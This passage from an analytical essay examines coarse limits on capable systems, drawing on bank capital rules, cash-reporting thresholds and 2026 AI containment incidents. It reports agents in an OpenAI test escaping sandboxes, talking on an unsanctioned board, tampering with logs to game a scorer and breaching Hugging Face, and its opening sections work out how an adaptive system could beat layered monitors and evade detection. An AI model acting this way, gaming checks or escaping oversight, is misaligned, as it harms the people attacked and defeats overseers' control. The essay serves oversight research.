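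It is hard to show that every route passes through that point. A spending limit covers every purchase from one account, but the system may be able to persuade somebody else to pay. A search will also concentrate on that point, since one failure there opens all the routes.

Several layers of defence give some protection against this. If three layers each miss 5% of attempts and their errors are independent, they jointly miss

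$$0.05^3 = 0.000125 = 0.0125\%$$

If all three layers miss the same 5% of attempts, the second and third add nothing. If they share a blind spot covering only 1% of attempts, and their other errors are independent, about 1% of attempts get past all three. That is about 80 times the rate if all their errors were independent.

An adaptive system may also work on the layers one at a time. A 5% miss rate means that about one option in 20 gets past a layer, so about one combination in 8,000 gets past all three. But if the system learns which layer stopped it, it might need no more than 20 tries for each, or 60 altogether. Layers multiply the difficulty of a search only if the system can't tell from a failure which part of its attempt worked.

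### Catching the search

A search leaves traces, so overseers may notice it before it succeeds. This reply attacks the third premise, that the system has enough tries. If the overseers have a 10% chance of detecting each probe, the chance that 44 probes go unseen is

$$0.9^{44} \approx 1\%$$

A search that takes 500,000 tries will almost certainly be detected. But a search that halves the possibilities with each try needs only 20, and has about a 12% chance of going undetected. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a 21% chance of detecting each try. Limiting feedback therefore makes detection more likely, because a system that learns less from each try needs more tries.

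Detection helps much less if the system can rehearse its search where overseers can't see it. A system that practises on a copy of the boundary may need only one attempt on the real one, and if overseers have a 10% chance of detecting each attempt, they will miss that one 90% of the time. Overseers must also do more than block the attempts they detect, because a system that is allowed to continue can try again.

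Repair addresses the fifth premise, that the regulator is slower than the search. Suppose that updates and new uses create four gaps a month, and each stays open for half a month on average. The average number open at any time is then

$$4 \times 0.5 = 2$$

If the gaps appear at random, at least one is open about 86% of the time, even if the overseers close every gap they find.

Whether the system finds a gap before it closes depends on how fast the system searches and how fast the overseers repair gaps. Suppose the system takes a month on average to find any particular gap, and that finding and repair each have a constant daily chance of happening. The system then finds a third of the gaps before they close, or about 1.3 a month. If it searches ten times faster, it finds about 3.3 a month. To limit even the slower system to one find in ten years, the overseers would have to close gaps in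 an hour and a half on average. Chin and colleagues count how often a regulator can intervene as part of its requisite variety, and on these figures speed matters much more than a wide choice of responses.

Slow repair is less dangerous if the overseers can stop the system while they work. They would still need to detect a gap before the system uses it, but the repair could take longer. They can stop the system only while nobody depends on it too heavily, and frequent stops would make it much less useful.

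### Removing the motive

The system might have no reason to cross the boundary, in which case even a boundary with many gaps can be safe. This is an objection to the fourth premise. A chess program has no use for a city's water supply, so nobody has to defend the reservoir against it. Many ordinary boundaries work partly because most people don't want to cross them.

But a motive can arise from a small mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines what happens when designers slightly reward something that is useful only as a means to a goal. For example, suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, and the system must then spend about 1,000 steps on routine work before it can reach the goal again. That averages about 0.1 points a step. If the designers mistakenly award 5 points for every step spent holding the means, the system scores far more by holding the means and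 never pursuing the goal.

The theorem concerns a deliberately simple example, so we can't infer from it how often designers make this mistake. But it shows that the size of an error in the reward is a poor predictor of the size of its effect. Money, access and computing power are useful for many goals, so a system that slightly overvalues them may have a motive to cross a boundary unrelated to its assigned task.

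Overseers might instead try to give the system a reason not to cross the boundary. A proponent in the discussion published by Forethought favours risk-averse AI systems, which value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Suppose such a system values ten units at 1 and 10,000 units at 4. It would then value a 10% chance of seizing 10,000 units at 0.4, so it would prefer a guaranteed ten units for cooperating. A system that valued every unit equally would take the gamble, which yields 1,000 units on average. This approach can work even if the system's aims differ somewhat from people's, but developers must give the system the right attitude to risk, and people must deliver the resources they promise.

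Confirming that a system has no motive to look for gaps is also hard. We would expect good behaviour in a test from a harmless system, but also from one that sees no advantage in crossing the boundary yet. Distinguishing them may require a detailed understanding of the system, which coarse targets were supposed to make unnecessary. And if developers keep whichever version of a model scores best, they can select one that exploits a gap even if no version has a motive to look for one.

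### Where the cost moves

The low-variety claim still holds in a limited form. A regulator that chooses between "continue" and "stop" can prevent a catastrophe even when an opponent chooses the disturbances, provided that it detects danger in time, the stop blocks every route to catastrophe, and the system can't change what the stop does. If a small gap remains, a strong search may find it in an afternoon, even if random disturbances would take centuries to hit it.

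Most of the effort therefore shifts from responding to checking that the simple response still works. The amount of checking can grow while the number of responses stays the same. For example, a system with twenty abilities can combine them in about a million ways, and one more ability doubles that number. The operator still has the same two buttons, but the engineers must rule out about a million new combinations, unless they can show that all of them pass through a point they already control.

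This is manageable for a chemical plant whose equipment changes once a year and whose dangerous reactions all need the same ingredient. It is much harder for a general AI agent with a network connection, because its developer may update it every few weeks and its users keep finding new things for it to do. If a full check takes six months, the version being checked will be out of use by the time the engineers finish.

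## How coarse limits have worked on banks and on AI systems

A bank that holds less capital than its rivals can earn more for its owners, so bankers have persistently looked for gaps in the limits set on them. Bank regulation therefore shows what happens to coarse limits over decades of such pressure. Limits on AI agents have a much shorter record, most of it from 2026.

### A simple ratio and a complicated one

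A bank's capital is the part of its funding that its owners stand to lose first. If losses use it up, the bank fails, so regulators set a minimum for capital relative to assets. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio is calculated the same way, except that safer assets count for less. Suppose a bank has £4 billion of capital, £50 billion of government bonds with a weight of zero, and £50 billion of business loans with a weight of 100%. Its leverage ratio is 4% and its risk-weighted ratio is 8%. If it swapped £30 billion of the loans for bonds, it would need only £1.6 billion of capital to stay at 8%, and its leverage ratio could fall to 1.6%.

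The Basel Accord of 1988, the first set of international rules, had only five risk weights. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England describe the accord and what followed in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). The accord filled 30 pages, and a supervisor could work out the ratios with pen and paper. But bankers exploited the coarse categories, and a later speech published by the BIS, a bank for central banks, mentions the concern that risk was migrating to assets with low weights. Regulators responded with finer categories and let large banks use their own models. The third version of the rules, in 2010, filled 616 pages, and the number of calculations a large bank had to make had grown from single figures to several million. Britain went from one financial regulator for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 to one for every 300 by 2011. In Ashby's terms,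 the regulators were trying to match the industry's variety with their own.

Haldane and Madouros tested whether the extra detail helped by looking at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them went into resolution or needed government intervention. The failed banks had risk-weighted ratios that did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1% level. A still cruder measure, the market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets, had about ten times the explanatory power of the official risk-weighted ratio.

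The ranking reversed when Haldane and Madouros looked at 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. In this sample the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure, but the leverage ratio was not. They suggest that because American regulators already enforced a leverage ratio, banks may have been encouraged to buy riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio would reveal. They also suggest that small regional banks may be simple enough for detailed risk weights to work.

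The first explanation would weaken the case for coarse limits, because it implies that the leverage ratio predicted well only where nobody was trying to satisfy it. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* gives some support to the second explanation. Across 417 failures between 2008 and 2012, the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

### How many failures a simple rule would have caught

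Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, repeated the exercise with 116 large banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. They tested eleven indicators and found the cut-off for each that best separated the banks that failed from those that survived. The leverage ratio tied for first place, with a cut-off of 4.15%, and the risk-weighted ratio ranked well below it.

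They also built a short decision tree. It flags a bank if its leverage ratio is low, or if the market value of its shares is low relative to its risk-weighted assets. Otherwise it clears any bank that borrows little from other financial institutions. It flags the remaining banks if their loans are large relative to their deposits.

| Rule | Failed banks flagged | Surviving banks flagged |
|---|---|---|
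| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 35% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 50% |
| Decision tree without the borrowing question | 87% | 63% |

If every bank had complete data, the four-question tree would have caught about three more failures than the leverage ratio and wrongly flagged about eleven more survivors. The tree is the better choice if a missed failure does more than about four times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation. It caught the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because the bank's leverage ratio was only 1.7%, although two of the other indicators looked healthy. It missed the American bank Wachovia, which passed on its loans and deposits but had large exposures to subprime mortgages that the questions did not cover.

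Aikman and colleagues chose the cut-offs in the table after they knew which banks had failed. To check how much this hindsight helped, they built trees from a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this 1,000 times. The trees did about as well as standard regressions that used more of the information. But more than a third of the banks failed, and this check can't correct for that. If only one bank in 100 were about to fail, the leverage rule would flag about 47 sound banks for each failing one, even with the same error rates.

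Simple rules also did well in a simulation of how often loan losses would exceed a bank's required capital. For loans rated from AA to B, the 1988 rules failed less often than a model with five years of data. For the riskiest loans the model did better, but it required two to three times more capital. Aikman and colleagues improved the model's results by adding a floor that kept its estimate of the chance of default from falling below half the historical average. With the floor, losses on the loans rated AA to B never exceeded capital. But unlike real banks, the simulated banks didn't adapt to the rules, as Aikman and colleagues acknowledge.

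### What happens when a ratio becomes a rule

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this in 2006 data on 76 large banks. Of the three ratios they compared, the risk-weighted ratio, which most countries regulated, was the worst predictor of failure. In North America, where regulators had also limited leverage, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio did. Elsewhere, the leverage ratio was the better predictor. Buckmann and colleagues note that differences in risk between regions could also explain this regional pattern.

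Their third ratio measures how much stable funding a bank has for its longer-term assets. Used together, so that a bank was flagged for falling below any one of them, the three ratios did no better than the leverage ratio at catching up to 80% of the failures, but raised fewer false alarms at higher targets. They also allowed each threshold to be looser. These thresholds would each have caught 85% of the failures:

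| | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ratio used alone | 5.00% | 9.04% | 109% |
| All three used together | 4.15% | 5.52% | 76% |

This favours a few coarse limits over a single one, because a banker who lowers one ratio by taking a different kind of risk may breach the limit on another.

Bankers object that the leverage ratio treats every asset as equally risky. A representative of the Clearing House, a bank industry group, argued in American Banker that this wouldn't matter if the ratio were only a backstop, but that the ratio was influencing what banks did. A bank at the minimum needs as much capital for safe bonds as for riskier loans, so it may swap the bonds for the loans.

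Grill, Lang and Smith (2015) estimate in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* that banks constrained by the ratio raised their risk-weighted assets by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points of total assets. Their estimates suggest that the limit still made banks safer, because banks had more capital to absorb losses. On the same estimates, banks with a 3% leverage ratio could raise their risk-weighted assets by six points and still be significantly less likely to get into distress. Smith (2020), in *The leverage ratio*, concludes that the feared surge in risk-taking doesn't seem to have happened.

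The studies show mainly that the leverage ratio would have identified many weak banks in one crisis, usually in countries that hadn't made it a rule. They don't show that a coarse rule prevented a crisis. The risk-weighted ratio barely distinguished the banks that were about to fail from the others. A better measure would have helped only if supervisors had acted on it during a boom, when nobody wanted them to.

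### Business that moves outside the boundary

*The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) argues that effective regulation penalises firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside, so business moves outside it. Before the financial crisis, for example, commercial banks set up separate investment vehicles that were subject to looser rules. Every bank covered by a limit can therefore comply with it while the danger grows elsewhere.

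*The fundamental principles of financial regulation* develops the argument using the proposal for "narrow banks", which would hold only safe assets and carry the government's guarantee. Other institutions could take risks and would be allowed to fail. Britain's Post Office and Trustee savings banks were similar to narrow banks in the nineteenth century. But narrow banks can't pay depositors as much, so in good times money moves to riskier institutions, until so many voters depend on those that the government has to protect them too. In a panic, the boundary between the two sectors makes the crisis worse, because depositors rush back to the protected one and the institutions they leave have to sell assets at any price. The paper applies the same criticism to a leverage ratio.

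Some of the report's other examples closely match Arbital's account of the nearest unblocked strategy. When the United States stopped companies from deducting salaries above $1 million from their taxable profits, companies paid executives in restricted stock and options. When regulators cap mortgages as a share of a home's value, borrowers may take out a second mortgage or borrow abroad. Several European countries discourage both moves by letting a lender repossess a home only if it holds the first claim in a national register. Regulators there don't have to find every hidden loan, because a lender without the right to repossess has little reason to make one.

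Gaps can also appear between reporting dates. Bankers tidy their accounts for the end of the year, when outsiders will see them, so *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* suggests asking for averages of monthly or weekly figures. According to Haldane and Madouros, American officials had begun by 1869 to request banks' reports on surprise dates, so that banks could not prepare for a particular day.

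### Payments just below a threshold

American banks must report any customer who deals in more than $10,000 of cash in a day. Customers can try to avoid this by splitting the money. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, gives the example of someone who deposits $9,900 at a time on different days. Depositing $990,000 this way takes 100 deposits and triggers no automatic report. Drug traffickers in Miami employed teams of people, known as smurfs, to travel between branches making small deposits.

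Congress responded in the 1980s by making it a crime to split payments to avoid a report. The justice department prosecuted 787 such cases, with 1,126 defendants, between 2009 and 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News. The simple threshold thus survived only with a second rule. That rule closes the gap in principle, but applying it requires judgement, because a customer's purpose is much harder to observe than an amount. FFIEC, which coordinates US bank examiners, warns staff not to assume that deposits of $9,900 on a Monday and again on a Wednesday are an evasion, since a shop might simply take that much. FinCEN has since told banks that they needn't report suspected splitting unless they have information that points to evasion, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*.

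When customers split payments to stay under the limit, an unusual number of payments fall just below it. Nershi (2024), in *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, looked for this bunching in transactions from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges and found that suspicious activity varied considerably between countries. Bunching can show that customers as a group avoid a threshold, but investigators can't use it to identify which of them are laundering money.

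Response is a bigger weakness here than detection. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that banks were filing about 62% more reports than in 2002, while law enforcement had used only a small portion of them. One likely reason for the growth is that nobody has raised the $10,000 threshold, which the GAO traces to 1972. It would be about $75,000 in 2024 prices. Inflation has made this threshold stricter than its designers intended, whereas better algorithms make a fixed cap on computing power looser than intended.

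### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in sandboxes (closed computing environments) with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI reports that they communicated without permission, reached the internet and gained access to other companies' systems. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and data.

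*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

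That is about 58% of the agents that used the board. The share of all agents in the test could be lower, because the 1,200 doesn't include agents that didn't use the board.

Spread over a week, 70,000 messages come to about seven a minute, more than anyone could have read as they arrived. But a single message between agents that should have been isolated was enough to show that the boundary had failed, so the overseers didn't have to understand the messages. This sort of alarm should be easy to design for a coarse target, and the only response needed here was to stop the test.

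OpenAI had earlier chances to respond. Its technical report lists two incidents before the intrusion. In May, agents used a shared internal service to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the same service and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. It published a disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Detection was patchy, but the failure to respond was clearer. More than five weeks passed between the May incident and the start of the message board's busiest period, and the tests continued.

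The boundary was also badly drawn, because OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but had them share infrastructure, where one flaw could undo the isolation of every sandbox at once. Misconfiguration explains less, since OpenAI attributes the final escape to a previously unknown vulnerability. No correct setting would have removed that vulnerability, although a design with less shared infrastructure might have made it harmless.

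The evidence is strong that the agents probed deliberately, but not that they wanted to escape. Greenblatt writes that the agents found a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, including by tampering with logs. OpenAI had said that the models were only trying to solve the evaluation problem. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. An ordinary test score was enough to motivate the probing, so overseers who look only for hostile intentions would have missed it.

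The evidence has limits. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which casts doubt on the records that any such investigation relies on. OpenAI also decided which period counted as the incident, and the published investigation covers only 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warning in May. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed no other information important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants a fuller inquiry in which investigators can rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much of the behaviour came from training, the reduced safeguards or the design of the test.

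Better security would have made this attack harder, but the researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Runs in which nothing happened

The Hugging Face incident is not enough to estimate how often containment fails. It became public because containment failed, and tests in which agents stay inside their sandboxes rarely make the news. Figures published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, help because they include the total number of runs. In 122 runs with the safeguards switched off, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in ten of the runs.

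About 8% of runs therefore included at least one such action, though with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5% to 14%. A rate of 8% is high for a system that people use repeatedly, because the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in 20 independent runs would be about 82%. But an unsanctioned action may not be dangerous, and because the safeguards were off, the figure reflects the agents' inclinations more than the protection users would have.

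The other 112 runs are harder to interpret. An agent may have stayed within its limits because it respected them, because it found no gap, or because it could finish the task without looking for one. The same problem affects every limit in this section. A bank that raised capital to meet a rule and then survived looks just like one that would have survived anyway, and a launderer who gave up leaves no suspicious deposits. A list of incidents makes coarse limits look worse than they are because it leaves out most successful deterrence, but it can also make them look better because it leaves out undetected breaches.

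### Developers' stop rules

AI developers also set tripwires for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models by how much harm they could do. In the 2023 version, the first, OpenAI said it would continue to develop a model only if the risk after safeguards was "High" or lower. The 2025 version requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and both before release and during development for models at the next level, Critical. It also commits OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

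The threshold had its first real test in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it formally classified Astra as Critical. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

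Detection worked in this case, and OpenAI acted before it had proof, as a cautious regulator should when a mistake could be catastrophic. The pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when the danger was great enough to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to continue. Nobody can yet tell from the public record whether the pauses made the model safe to release or only delayed its release.

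On 20 September an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents earlier in the summer. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence so far that a developer's own limit can work, since OpenAI found the fault before release and gave up the launch because of it.

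Anthropic weakened its stop rule before any alarm had gone off. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its February 2026 policy dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The failure was in the company's willingness to respond. There is some sense in the change, since a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But under intense competition hardly anyone has a significant lead, so the rule is weakest when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

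Anthropic halted some work in August 2026, including outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and some higher-risk training, so a company can pause without a pledge when an incident is fresh. Bank regulators have learned not to rely on such voluntary restraint. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* observes that everyone demands tougher rules after a crash, when people are already cautious, and nobody wants them in a boom. It therefore recommends rules fixed in advance, with sanctions that increase in steps up to closing the bank. AI developers' rules for stopping work have no equivalent, because the company that wrote a rule can rewrite it before it applies.

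Governments could take that choice away from the companies. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and to enforce them. It leaves governments to choose the limits. As of early October 2026, they had not announced such an agreement, so there was no common limit for inspectors to check or governments to enforce.
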